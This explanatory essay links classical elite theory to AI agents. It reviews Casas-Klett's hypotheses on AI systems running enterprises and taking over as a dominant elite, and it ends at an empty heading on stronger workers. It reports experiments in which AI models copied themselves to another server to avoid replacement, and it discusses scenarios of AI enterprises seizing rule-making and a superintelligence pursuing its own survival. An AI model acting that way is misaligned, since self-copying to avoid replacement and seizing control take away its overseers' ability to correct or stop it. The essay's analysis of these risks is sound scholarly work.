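# AI agents and elites: whether advanced AI changes who holds power, and whether elite theory still applies

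## Elites, power and AI agents: the background

Elite theory, a body of work in sociology and political science, holds that a small, organised minority governs every large society, whatever its constitution. The Sicilian jurist Gaetano Mosca, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and the German-born sociologist Robert Michels founded it in the decades around 1900. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills revived it in the 1950s with a study of who ran the United States. All four wrote about human rulers, who needed other humans to carry out their orders. AI agents, computer systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do some of that work, which is a reason to re-examine what these writers assumed.

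### Elites and power

Political sociologists define the elite as the people whose positions in powerful organisations let them regularly and substantially affect major political or economic outcomes. This is narrower than the everyday use of "elite", which can mean the rich, the highly educated or the fashionable. Finance ministers, heads of large banks and generals who command armies all fit the narrower definition. An assassin doesn't, because he may change the course of a country but only once, and neither does a voter, who takes part in every election but has almost no effect on the result.

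Non-elites are everyone else, including many well-paid people, such as surgeons and senior programmers, who hold no position from which to shape national events. A counter-elite consists of people with elite skills or resources who organise against those in power. Before 1914, the leaders of the German Socialist Party were a counter-elite in national politics, but Michels argued that they were the rulers inside their own party.

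"Power" also covers two things. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, and "power over" is the ability to get others to act as one wishes. Suppose every farmer in a valley buys a better pump. Each has more power to water land, but the farmer who owns the river bank still decides who gets water. His power over the others may have grown, because their expensive pumps will stand idle if he refuses. Elite theory is mostly about power over. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) counted as powerful those "able to realize their will, even if others resist it". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who disagreed with Mills on most other points, gave a similar definition in 1957, writing that one person has power over another to the extent that she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do.

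### Four accounts of why the few rule

Mosca asked why the majority obeys a minority weaker than itself, and answered that the minority is organised. A hundred people who act together can deal with a thousand who do not, because they face the thousand one at a time, and the larger the society, the harder it is for the majority to combine. The top few still cannot govern alone. They rule through a second stratum, a much larger body of officials, officers and managers from which they also draw recruits. Mosca thought a state's stability depended more on the quality of this stratum than on that of the top few. In the English edition of his main work, extracted as *On the Ruling Class*, Mosca (1939) also observed that every governing class tends to justify its power by some universal moral principle, which he called the political formula. Old nobilities claimed supernatural descent, some writers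 of his own day used Darwin to make a similar claim, and elected governments appeal to the will of the people.

Mosca also explained why ruling classes decline, and this is the part of his book that bears most directly on new technology. He argued that a ruling class holds power because it commands the capacities its society needs most at the time, which may be skill in war, priestly learning, wealth or technical expertise. In ancient Egypt, the ability to write hieroglyphs opened the way to office. Families with such advantages try to pass them on, and Mosca noted that even competitive examinations favour candidates whose parents can pay for long preparation and know the right people. But when a new source of wealth appears, or knowledge gains practical importance, the make-up of the ruling class changes too. The Venetian nobles lost their hold once they stopped commanding the galleys, and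 Rome's aristocracy declined when it was no longer the only source of generals and provincial governors.

Pareto defined the elite by ability. He proposed marking everyone out of ten for performance in their own line of work and calling those with the highest marks the elite. Morality doesn't affect the mark, so a swindler who stays out of prison scores well. The governing elite are the members of this group with a considerable share in government. Pareto's main idea was the circulation of elites. In a healthy society, able people rise from below a few at a time and incapable people drop out of the top. If this movement slows, incapable people accumulate at the top and able people below, until a revolution replaces the old elite with a new one. Peter Turchin's much later theory of elite overproduction starts from a similar group of frustrated aspirants. Pareto added that rulers tend to be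 either "foxes", who govern by cunning and bargaining, or "lions", who govern by force and conviction, and that each type's weaknesses give the other an opening.

Michels (1970) picked the case least favourable to elite theory, the socialist parties and trade unions of his time, which existed to bring about equality. *Oligarchy*, a reprint of long extracts from his *Political Parties* of 1911, traces how they still came to be ruled by the few. Thousands of members cannot meet often enough to settle current business, so they appoint delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. One league of Italian farm workers elected its chief only by a four-fifths majority, and every member had to sign his authorisation before he could negotiate over wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. As the work grows more complicated, delegates need skill in law, bookkeeping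 and public speaking, and it is no longer sensible to choose them by chance.

So the organisations began to train specialists. From 1906 the German socialists ran a school for officials in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Specialists come to know things the members do not, and nobody can replace them at short notice. Most members, Michels thought, grumble a little but are glad that somebody else is doing the work. Leaders learn to exploit this dependence. In May 1906, after a quarrel with the rank and file over the general strike, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian Chamber resigned their seats, and the voters sent all but three of them back. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which became known as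 the iron law of oligarchy, and he named its principal cause as the "technical indispensability of leadership".

Michels's evidence comes largely from a few European labour movements, much of it from Germany, so "law" is a strong word for his conclusion. One of his supporting arguments is also out of date. He pointed out that no orator could make himself heard by ten thousand people, but loudspeakers solved that problem within a generation. His argument from expertise does not depend on how far a voice carries and is harder to dismiss. He also conceded that members can change their leaders, though they cannot do without them. But he believed that when a leader really is in danger, the threat usually comes from a rival group of leaders and only appears to come from the members.

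Mills shifted attention from powerful people to the posts they held. He argued that in 1950s America, decisions of national consequence were made at the top of three hierarchies: the large corporations (two or three hundred of which dominated the economy), the executive branch of the federal government, and the military. He called these top positions the command posts. In his account, families, churches and schools adapted to what the three hierarchies did, and Congress belonged to the middle levels of power. He argued that the hundred most powerful people in the country would be powerless without their institutions and the staff, money and publicity that went with them, because "power is not of a man". The posts were also becoming interchangeable. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, used his military prestige to become president of a university and then of the United States. Because a slump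 or a war now involved all three hierarchies, their leaders increasingly had to take one another into account when they acted.

This claim is about one country at one time, whereas Mosca and Michels said they had found something close to a universal rule. It also conflicts with Pareto, for whom ability marks out an elite and the post is a consequence. If power comes with the post, an outstandingly able person without one has no power.

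### Dahl's objection and the reply

The best-known critic of elite theory was Dahl, a pluralist, who thought power in a democracy was scattered among many groups, with different groups winning on different issues. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he objected that believers can put the theory in a form that nobody could disprove. If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to run it, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders turn out not to run it either, the believer can say there are others behind those, and so on without end.

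Dahl proposed a test for the claim that an elite rules. Whoever makes the claim must define the group in advance, and not simply as "the people who get what they want". They must then collect a fair sample of important decisions on which this group and other groups wanted different things, and show that the group regularly prevailed. Dahl also warned that a group's resources do not by themselves prove that it governs, because a group with great potential for control may still lose if its members cannot agree. The sociologist G. William Domhoff quotes, with some irritation, a passage in which Dahl finds it "astounding" that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had written a study of power in a single American city, had seriously tried to examine a set of specific cases.

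Domhoff, who has spent his career studying the American power structure, belongs to a tradition that sees organisations as the key to power. *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* contrasts this approach with pluralism, which starts from individual preferences and voluntary groups, and Marxism, which starts from classes. Domhoff's answer to the critique is that Dahl, by insisting on a single way of measuring power, made a dispute about America look like a dispute about method. He traced this insistence to logical positivism, the philosophical school which held that a statement of fact has meaning only if observation can check it. Domhoff himself looks at several signs together: who holds the wealth, who lives longest and best, who controls the main economic institutions, and who dominates government.

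Mills had published another possible reply two years before Dahl's article. He wrote that when people in pivotal positions fail to decide, that failure is itself an act, and often has greater consequences than the decisions they do make. An elite that keeps a question off the agenda never has to win a vote on it, so a researcher who counts contested decisions will miss the elite's influence.

That seems right, but if both acting and not acting count as power, it is hard to think of anything an elite could do that would count against the theory, and Dahl's regress arises again. A workable compromise is to name the group in advance, as Dahl demanded, but to look more widely for evidence, for instance at popular proposals that never reached a vote.

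*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the most quoted attempt to run something like Dahl's test. It compared public preferences with policy outcomes on 1,779 issues and found that economic elites and organised business groups had a substantial independent effect on what the US government did, while average citizens had little or none. Critics reanalysed the data and found that when the rich and the middle class wanted different things, the rich got their way in 53 per cent of cases and the middle class in 47 per cent. The study's proxy for economic elites is also a problem, because it used the views of people at the ninetieth percentile of income, who are more likely to be dentists and middle managers than people in command posts. The study is therefore evidence that money influences policy, but it provides almost no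 evidence on whether a small group in Mills's sense rules.

Dahl's standard applies to claims about AI with little change. Anyone who claims that an AI company or AI system has become a ruling power should be able to name the decisions it won and the parties who wanted a different outcome.

### AI agents in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model only responds to prompts. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, such as a web search, code to run or an email to send. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. The loop repeats until the task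 is done or something stops it.

The amount of human supervision varies a great deal. In a cautious set-up, a person approves every action. With more freedom, the agent works alone and stops for approval only before steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as a payment. Many users now give an agent a goal and check only the result. With the least supervision, nobody checks unless an alarm goes off, and the agent may start and direct other agents. The same model can run under any of these arrangements, so an agent's autonomy depends on what people permit as well as on what the system can do.

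The most widely used measure of AI ability comes from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a table METR published in January 2026, lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above that length. Stronger models have since been released. However, these are mostly software tasks with a clear finish, and a model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable to run a ministry unsupervised. Help Net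 Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The second stratum has never before included a worker who can be copied, needs no salary and can do part of a day's technical work alone. This raises three questions. The first is who gains. Agents might give ordinary people the kind of expert help that only the powerful could afford, or they might let the powerful do without the people they used to depend on, and both could happen at once. The second is whether an AI system could itself hold elite power. Pareto graded people out of ten on ability, so a sufficiently able machine would seem to qualify under his definition, while Mills would ask what post it holds. The third is which of the theories would survive.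 Mosca's majority obeys because it cannot organise, and Michels's members submit because they lack the time and knowledge to manage their own affairs. It is not obvious that either would stay true of people who had capable agents working for them.

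## Casas-Klett's ten hypotheses about AI and elites

Tomas Casas-Klett, who teaches at the University of St. Gallen's School of Management in Switzerland, makes the most direct attempt to answer these questions in *Towards an Elite Theory of Economic Development* (2026). He argues that a country prospers when its elites mostly produce value and stagnates when they mostly take it from others. The epilogue, *Judgments atop hierarchies*, sets out ten hypotheses about AI. For each one, he gives a case for accepting it and a case for rejecting it, and names the outcome he thinks is better for people, but he doesn't say how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

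### Value, bargaining power and contests among elites

In the book's preface, *The conceptual and exploratory nature of this inquiry*, Casas-Klett states the assumption behind the whole theory, that people either create value or transfer it from someone else. Value means anything that humans think is worth appropriating. A chapter on growth, *Towards the elite theory of economic development (ETED)*, illustrates a transfer with an example from the economist James Buchanan. An entrepreneur persuades the government to grant him a monopoly and keep competitors out. His customers pay more and he grows rich, but he has produced nothing new and society as a whole is worse off. Most enterprises both create and transfer value. For example, a company creates value by inventing a drug, then transfers value to itself by lobbying for a longer patent.

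An "elite business model" is any arrangement through which an elite makes its living, including corporations, civil services, labour unions and Caesar's conquest of Gaul. The chapter *Towards measurements for an elite theory of economic development* defines elites as the people who run the models with the highest residual income, meaning what remains for those in charge after everyone else has had their share. This definition is more economic than Mills's, and a machine could meet it more easily, because a computer system might run a very profitable enterprise without holding any office.

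The weaker the bargaining power of the workers, suppliers, customers and taxpayers who deal with the enterprise, the more of the value they create goes to its owners. The same chapter treats power as potential future extraction. An elite needs power to extract value, but it may have a great deal of power and choose not to use it that way. The Elite Quality Index, a country ranking that Casas-Klett co-edits, therefore gives less weight to power than to the value that elites currently create or take.

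Elites also fight one another over the rules. Casas-Klett holds that institutions such as courts, laws and regulators restrain an elite only when a rival elite uses them against it. These contests take place in markets, in government and in what he calls the narrative market, where elites compete for public opinion. One of his examples is the dispute over whether OpenAI could give up its non-profit status, in which voters had no say. Elon Musk opposed the change in court, and Meta supported him with a letter to California's attorney general, warning that other start-ups might do the same. Elites sometimes seek non-elite allies to beat a rival, and in his theory this is the main way ordinary people's interests get into law.

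The ten hypotheses apply this machinery to AI. Several of them make sense only if an earlier one is true:

| | Hypothesis | What it presupposes | Outcome he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI gives non-elites so much power that elites disappear | – | True |
| 2 | AI elite agency: autonomous AI systems run elite enterprises | – | False |
| 3 | AI develops a will to live | – | False |
| 4 | AI systems rewrite society's rules | 2 | False |
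| 5 | Elite singularity: AI enterprises together form the dominant elite | 2 and 4 | False |
| 6 | Rival AI systems within that elite check one another | 2 and 5 | True |
| 7 | AI enterprises give humans value without being paid for it | 2 | True |
| 8 | AI enterprises take value that humans created | 2 | False |
| 9 | The AI elite as a whole promotes human development | 2 and 5 | True |
| 10 | A single all-knowing AI pursues its own survival and stops helping humanity | 2, 3 and 5, with 6 false | False |

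His preferences for rivalry among AI systems and for generous AI enterprises are therefore second-best. He would rather have no AI elite at all.

### Whether AI ends the power gap

The optimistic hypothesis says that AI will raise non-elites to the level of elites, so that the distinction disappears. Elites know and trust one another, so they can strike deals and organise large numbers of people more easily than outsiders can. If machine intelligence were nearly free, a farmers' cooperative could find partners, draft contracts and plan production as well as a multinational does, and the elite would lose its advantage. Casas-Klett goes much further, arguing that firms and states, which he thinks are held together by power, would either become egalitarian or dissolve. Most scarcity would end, and people would keep the value they create because nobody would be strong enough to take it from them.

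He supports the beginning of this argument with two studies of workers. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT narrowed the productivity gap between workers, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped less able workers more. Neither result is about bargaining power. A junior programmer who becomes almost as productive as a senior one has more power to write software, but their employer gains power over both if it can now replace either of them more easily. No evidence supports the later steps, such as the dissolution of states. Casas-Klett also admits in a footnote that the whole argument assumes nobody can own AI exclusively, and that many people find this improbable.

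The case for rejecting the hypothesis is that elites have captured the gains from new technology throughout history. Casas-Klett relies on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, but their claim is more conditional than his. They argue that a small group will take most of the value of AI if society lets that group decide the direction of the technology. Casas-Klett then describes how elites might capture the gains from AI. The owners of the best models would have the next version, or the one after it, before the public, and could use the head start to make inventions or trade stocks. They would form a cartel and lobby for rules that protect it. Companies that now give their models away, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would eventually withdraw the licence.

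Developers do use their own models before releasing them, so the head start is real, though Casas-Klett offers no evidence of how much anyone gains by it. The prediction about free models is weaker, because a company can stop publishing new models but would struggle to recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Non-elites would then still have free AI, though it would fall further behind each year.

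Casas-Klett adds that AI would slow the circulation of elites. New elites have traditionally come from what he calls the managerial, technical and creative class, which increasingly capable AI would put out of work. This class is close to Mosca's second stratum. Elsewhere in the epilogue, he suggests that its members should in many ways be more able than the elites above them, citing a finding that the top 1 per cent of earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below. If he is right, AI would close the main route by which able people replace less able ones. This would be unfair, and it would also reduce innovation, which in his theory comes mostly from contests between established elites and newcomers.

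So far AI has also worked in the other direction, by bringing new people to the top. In the epilogue, Casas-Klett asks whether the technology executives around Donald Trump might speed up elite circulation by pushing older, more extractive elites aside. AI could have both effects in turn, first bringing in newcomers and then making it harder for others to follow. Researchers could check this using records such as the Swiss database mentioned in his chapter on measurement, which has more than 40,000 entries on political, economic, administrative and academic elites in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. If he is right, such records should show fewer people rising from middle management and longer stays at the top, with the change coming earliest in the industries that adopted AI earliest. It would still be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of, say, a wave of mergers.

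Researchers could also test the broader hypothesis. Casas-Klett helped develop a rating that estimates how much value a company creates and how much it takes from others. Rating the same AI companies every year would show whether customers, workers and suppliers were keeping a larger or smaller share of the value. But researchers would first have to decide who created that value. A language model's value comes partly from the company's engineers and partly from the millions of people whose writing the company trained it on, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit.

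Casas-Klett would like the end of elites to come true, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. The epilogue opens by warning that societies stagnate when administrators and rules replace the judgement of those at the top. He could reply that machine intelligence would supply what elites now supply. But he rejects the hypothesis partly because he thinks societies need hierarchies for more than efficient coordination, and if that is true, it is not obvious why their disappearance would be good.

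### AI systems in charge of elite enterprises

If AI does not end the power gap, human elites may stay in power with better tools. Casas-Klett's hypothesis of "AI elite agency", that AI systems themselves take power, needs a separate argument. A bank whose directors use AI to outmanoeuvre their customers has become more powerful, but the directors still decide what the bank does. Evidence that AI favours the powerful is therefore not evidence that AI has power. AI could both end the power gap between humans and become an elite, in a bleak sense, if AI systems took every important position and left all humans equal because none had any power over the others.

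Casas-Klett holds that an AI system has elite agency only if it makes its own decisions, puts them into effect in the human world, and is good at two kinds of leadership: gathering power and converting power into income. Knowing almost everything about the economy is not enough. A program that picks shares for a fund manager does not qualify, however much money it makes, and neither does an adviser whose recommendations a minister always follows but could ignore. The second example is less clear, because after enough years the minister may no longer know how to decide without the adviser.

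The case against AI elite agency is that machines will stay worse than people at building relationships, acting under uncertainty and weighing trade-offs that have no correct answer. Even if they catch up, on this view, safeguards built into law and culture will keep them out of command. As an example of such safeguards, Casas-Klett quotes a passage from the AI company Anthropic's safety policy about a model that could copy itself and gather resources but that people could still stop with a focused effort. The passage describes a level of danger and does not show that anyone would make that effort. Anthropic also wrote the policy itself and can change it.

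The case in favour begins with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI system has to turn a starting investment into a much larger sum. Casas-Klett imagines a system that passes, runs a huge company a few years later, learns to read people's intentions, and takes over one sector after another until making a profit involves no human decisions. As a present-day example, he cites Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot" that the Chinese gaming company NetDragon named as a chief executive. He also suggests that presidents may come to follow AI advice in practice. Tang Yu's title is weak evidence that it runs anything. Stronger evidence would be a decision that the human managers opposed and could not reverse. This is Dahl's test on a small scale, and an outsider with access to company records could carry it out today.

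Casas-Klett treats the possibility that AI develops a will to live as a separate matter. He borrows the phrase from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and adds, following Friedrich Nietzsche, that anything with a will to live will also want power. He cites writers who reject the idea because they hold that machines feel nothing and that people who think otherwise are projecting. As supporting evidence, he cites tests in which Meinke and colleagues (2024) saw AI models try to copy themselves to another server, which he reads as resistance to death. The experimenters had given the models a goal and let them discover that someone planned to replace them with a system that would pursue a different one. Copying themselves was a way to keep pursuing their goal, so the result does not show that the models valued their own existence. He also suggests that chatbots may suffer when they struggle with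 a request and that this would explain why they make things up, but there is no evidence for this.

AI elite agency does not depend on an inner life, just as a chess program does not need one to attack a king. A company's owners could tell a system to maximise profit, and the system might gather money, allies and influence because they help it do so.

### From writing the rules to elite singularity

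The next hypothesis is that AI systems with elite agency would rewrite the rules of society. This should follow almost automatically from Casas-Klett's own theory, which treats elites as the main cause of institutional change. Yet his case for rejecting the hypothesis describes AI systems that may run elite enterprises while human law keeps them away from the levers of power. Such a system would be an elite that could not shape the rules, and he says no human elite has ever lacked that ability. So either his theory has an exception or the system doesn't have elite agency.

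Casas-Klett's proposed safeguards range from a legal duty to shut down any system its owner can no longer control to building network hubs on top of explosives. The opposing case is more convincing because it doesn't require the machine to have ambitions. Rival companies and countries each expect to gain by giving AI more authority, and each fears what will happen if the others do it first. They hand over the ability to make rules piece by piece, and he argues that once human elites have lost it, they never get it back.

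Casas-Klett calls the end of this process the "elite singularity", the point at which autonomous AI enterprises together form the dominant elite. The term concerns who governs, whereas the better-known "technological singularity" refers to runaway growth in machine intelligence. In his account, AI enterprises at first work closely with human ones. But the AI enterprises gain experience faster, win more of the contests over rules, build a coalition at the centre of the economy and eventually exclude the humans. Human politicians and executives might go on competing with one another, but the result would no longer matter to anyone else.

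Casas-Klett's case against elite singularity relies on rules, such as requiring political leaders and chief executives to be human. Such a rule might achieve little, because a human chief executive who signs whatever the system recommends would satisfy it, just as Tang Yu can hold a title while people make the decisions. It would do more good to require that a named person be able to overrule the system, and to check periodically that someone does.

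He also says little about why AI enterprises should side with one another against humans. An AI-run power company and an AI-run steelmaker would benefit from different electricity prices, as their human-run equivalents do now. Elite singularity could still happen without such an alliance, because it only requires that every party with significant power be an AI system. An aristocracy can likewise rule a country while its members fight among themselves. But elite singularity does require several uncertain steps in a row. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI elite agency has a 50% chance of arriving, rule-making then has a 90% chance of following, and AI enterprises then have a 50% chance of displacing every human elite. The probability of elite singularity would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22.5%.

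An investigator could detect elite singularity before it was complete by running Dahl's test on decisions over which AI-run and human-run organisations disagreed. Nobody has yet identified an organisation in which an AI system has the final word, so the test cannot be run now, and there are no cases from which to estimate how likely elite singularity is.

### Rivalry within an AI elite

Casas-Klett thinks that if elite singularity happened, the most important question would be whether the AI systems competed with each other. In his theory, only rival elites restrain an elite, so a world with many AI enterprises, each strong in its own sector, would be safer for humans than a world with one. Humans would be non-elites by then, and could ally with whichever AI systems treated them best.

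Casas-Klett gives two main reasons why rivalry would not last. The first is based on a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that thousands of digital agents can share what they learn by sharing the strengths of the connections in their neural networks. Casas-Klett infers that AI systems would merge. But this kind of sharing only works between copies of the same network, so two companies' models with different designs could not pool their knowledge this way. Their owners, or the systems themselves if they had no owners, would also have to choose to share.

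The second piece of support is a chess match in which AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Casas-Klett writes that in an economy run by AI, Stockfish would lack the resources for a rematch and would fade away. In fact, Stockfish's volunteer developers gave it a neural network in 2020 and it went on winning computer championships, while DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in one. Stockfish could recover because losing the match took nothing away from it. An AI enterprise that lost its customers, its computers and its right to operate might not recover, so the analogy at least shows why it matters whether a competitor that loses one contest still has the means to enter another. Researchers can already study simple versions of this in experiments on groups of agents.

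A larger difficulty with the hopeful version is that AI elites might compete fiercely without needing human support. Earlier in the epilogue, Casas-Klett argues that if non-elites contribute less to the economy, competing elites will have less reason to seek them as allies, and spending on schools, health and public services will fall. The same reasoning applies to AI elites. Their rivalry would protect people only if people still had something that helped one AI system beat another, such as votes, legal authority or control of the electricity supply.

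### What an AI elite would leave for humans

The remaining four hypotheses concern how AI rulers would treat people. Two of them are about individual enterprises, so they require AI elite agency but not elite singularity. The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Casas-Klett restates it in terms of dividing value, asking whether an AI enterprise would give humans value that they had not paid for and were too weak to demand, and whether it would take value that humans had created.

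An enterprise could do both, and according to his own theory every elite does. It might supply cheap medicines and also seize farmland for its data centres. It might also do neither, and trade fairly with people until it no longer needed them. Showing that an AI enterprise was generous in one respect would therefore not be enough. One would need the balance, which his company rating tries to calculate.

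Casas-Klett argues for generosity by pointing to new antibiotics and other discoveries whose benefits spread well beyond the inventor, and to economic work on elites who gave up power voluntarily. The objection is that giving to a powerless party uses resources, however few, and an autonomous system might see no reason to give them up. He argues for extraction on the grounds that AI will have learned from human records, in which the strong usually exploit the weak, and will have noticed how people treat animals. The objection is that a sufficiently advanced system might have nothing to gain from human work and would leave people alone. All of these arguments attribute motives to a kind of system that doesn't exist, and it is easy to make any of them sound convincing.

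The last two hypotheses assume elite singularity, and Casas-Klett says his inquiry ends closer to science fiction than to economics. In the better future, the AI elite acts as an ideal government. It works out who creates value and who takes it, corrects the balance and designs laws accordingly, all at almost no cost to itself. Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning, arguing that no planner could ever have the knowledge it required, and Casas-Klett wonders whether he would have said the same of a superintelligence. His answer is partly discouraging, because the system would need a record of every payment, contract, email and sensor reading in society. Creating that record would take institutional change that he calls inconceivable at present, and the energy needed to keep it would limit how complete it could be.

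In the worse future, the AI elite is benevolent only as a tactic, and stops when it no longer needs human cooperation. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a "stationary bandit", a ruler who expects to stay, has reason to leave his subjects enough to keep producing. Casas-Klett replies that this would not help people whose production had become worthless to the ruler. He compares those who remained useful to horseshoe crabs, which companies harvest for their blue blood. The AI elite might get rid of human elites early, because they are a rival source of organisation, and keep the skilled manual workers who maintain its data centres.

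In the final hypothesis, a single all-knowing superintelligence tries to outlast the universe. Living things survive by drawing order from their surroundings, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called negative entropy, and this system would stop sharing any of it with humanity. Casas-Klett prefers the alternative, in which helping people requires so little of the system that it keeps doing it. This is the only hypothesis for which he requires the machine to have a will to live, because it is the only one in which survival is the machine's ultimate aim. In the others, survival and power are means to a further goal, such as profit. Even here, the requirement may be stronger than he needs, because a system with no inner life might behave the same way if someone gave it a task it could never finish.

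## What it means for AI agents to strengthen elites or non-elites

Suppose a tenants' association and a property company both use AI agents to prepare for a planning hearing, and both submit better arguments than they could have a year earlier. Both have made an absolute gain, meaning that each can do more than before. But the committee will either grant or refuse permission, so a better submission helps only if it is better than the other side's. The side that improved more has made a relative gain, meaning that its power has risen compared with the other's.

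Casas-Klett's first hypothesis, that AI will end the power gap, is about whether non-elites gain relative to elites. People also benefit from absolute gains. A tenant whose agent explains a hospital letter is better off whatever agents her landlord has, because nobody was competing with her to understand it. The difference between relative and absolute gains becomes important when people want incompatible things, such as different prices for the same house or opposite verdicts in the same case.

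### A contest in numbers

Economists often describe such conflicts with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, an American economist who used it to study lobbying. If the elite commits resources x to a contest and non-elites commit y, the elite's share of the prize is:

share = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

When the prize can't be divided, the share is the elite's chance of winning it. The exponent m measures how decisive a difference in resources is. At m = 0, resources make no difference and each side gets half. As m rises, the share of the side with more resources approaches 100%. Tullock let both sides choose how much to spend, but fixed amounts are enough here. The numbers below are invented, so only the direction of each change matters.

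| Case | Elite | Non-elites | m | Elite's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| Agents double what each side has | 20 | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| Agents add 10 to each side | 20 | 15 | 1 | 57% |
| The contest becomes more decisive | 10 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| Agents add 10 and the contest becomes more decisive | 20 | 15 | 2 | 64% |

Doubling represents agents whose usefulness depends on what their owner already has, such as money to run more of them, private data, or staff who know what to ask for. Everyone can do twice as much, but each side's share stays the same. If the agents cost money, both sides pay for them without gaining share, but neither can safely stop using them. If non-elites went back to 5 while the elite stayed at 20, the elite's share would rise to 80 per cent.

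Adding 10 to each side represents an agent that is equally useful to everyone, such as one that gives a cleaner the same legal advice as it gives a bank. The elite gains as much as anyone in absolute terms, but its power relative to everyone else's falls.

In the fourth case, nobody's resources change, but an advantage over rivals brings a larger gain. Human shoppers often settle for the nearest acceptable offer, which keeps many slightly worse sellers in business. If every shopper had an agent that compared all the offers and picked the best, a seller with a small advantage could take most of the market.

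In the last row, both sides get equal help but the contest is more decisive, and most of the levelling disappears. If m rose above about 2.4, the elite would have more than its original 67 per cent. Predicting who gains therefore requires knowing both whether agents add to each side's resources or multiply them, and how decisive they make the contest.

### Unequal agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inequalities in the availability, quality and quantity of people's agents. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, digital skill and whether a company offers one in their country. Quality includes the intelligence of the underlying model and the agent's speed, reliability, manner and access to outside systems. An agent that reasons very well but has no access to a bank account or a land registry can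 only give advice. Whoever controls those systems therefore partly controls how useful other people's agents are.

Quantity is the least familiar of these and probably the most important for elites. An accountant gains nothing from ten copies of a spreadsheet program because she can only work on one at a time, but ten agents can do ten jobs while she does something else. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce, and argue that it separates agents from earlier tools. Money has always bought labour, but recruiting a hundred analysts takes months, while running a hundred agents may take minutes. Sharp and colleagues also report that very similar agents do overlapping work, so each extra one contributes less. A hundred copies of one model are therefore less useful than a hundred different analysts.

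The other difference from earlier tools is that agents can compete directly with each other. If two people delegate a negotiation to unequal agents, the agents may settle it before either person reads any of it, whereas people with unequal word processors still have to argue with each other themselves.

*Agentic Inequality* offers a framework and a research agenda but no new measurements, and it leaves open whether agents will strengthen elites or non-elites. The same agents that let a company flood a public consultation with submissions could help a residents' group draft its first one. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, mainly from experiments on people who work with AI and on agents that bargain.

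### Where weaker workers gain most

Since 2023 economists have run many experiments in which some workers get an AI assistant and others do not. The early ones used chatbots now several generations old, and most found levelling, meaning that weaker performers gained more than stronger ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) collects the main figures. Noy and Zhang's study of ChatGPT, which Casas-Klett cites, had 444 professionals do writing tasks. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43 per cent and those in the upper half by 17 per cent. Among 5,172 customer-support workers, novices and less skilled workers resolved 30 to 34 per cent more issues an hour, while the most experienced gained little.

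All these people had already passed a hiring process, so the weakest of them were not very weak. To study a wider range of ability, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 in late 2025, some with little education beyond secondary school and others with most or all of a degree. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, had to work out from several documents what had gone wrong in the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Without AI, the better educated scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139.

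This narrows the gap more than the third row of the table allows for. If AI had added the same amount to everyone's work, the absolute gap between the groups would have stayed the same and only the relative gap would have shrunk. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats that relative shrinkage as arithmetic, and treats whether AI adds equally to everyone's work as the economic question. In Argentina it added more to the work of people who had less to start with, presumably because the assistant did much of the reasoning and writing for them.

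AI also sometimes narrows the gap between workers partly by making the best ones worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which the weakest customer-service workers improved most, while the top performers' service got worse. The AI tool seems to have disrupted routines that already worked well.

Some of the gains also disappear when people lose access to the AI. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions, the less educated did slightly better than similar people who had never had it, but a gap of 0.2 standard deviations reopened between the two educational groups. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers', but on a later task without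 AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors on average had gained nothing. People who need continued access to AI to keep a new ability depend on whoever sets the terms of that access, and this dependence gives the provider a form of power over them.

### Where stronger workers gain most

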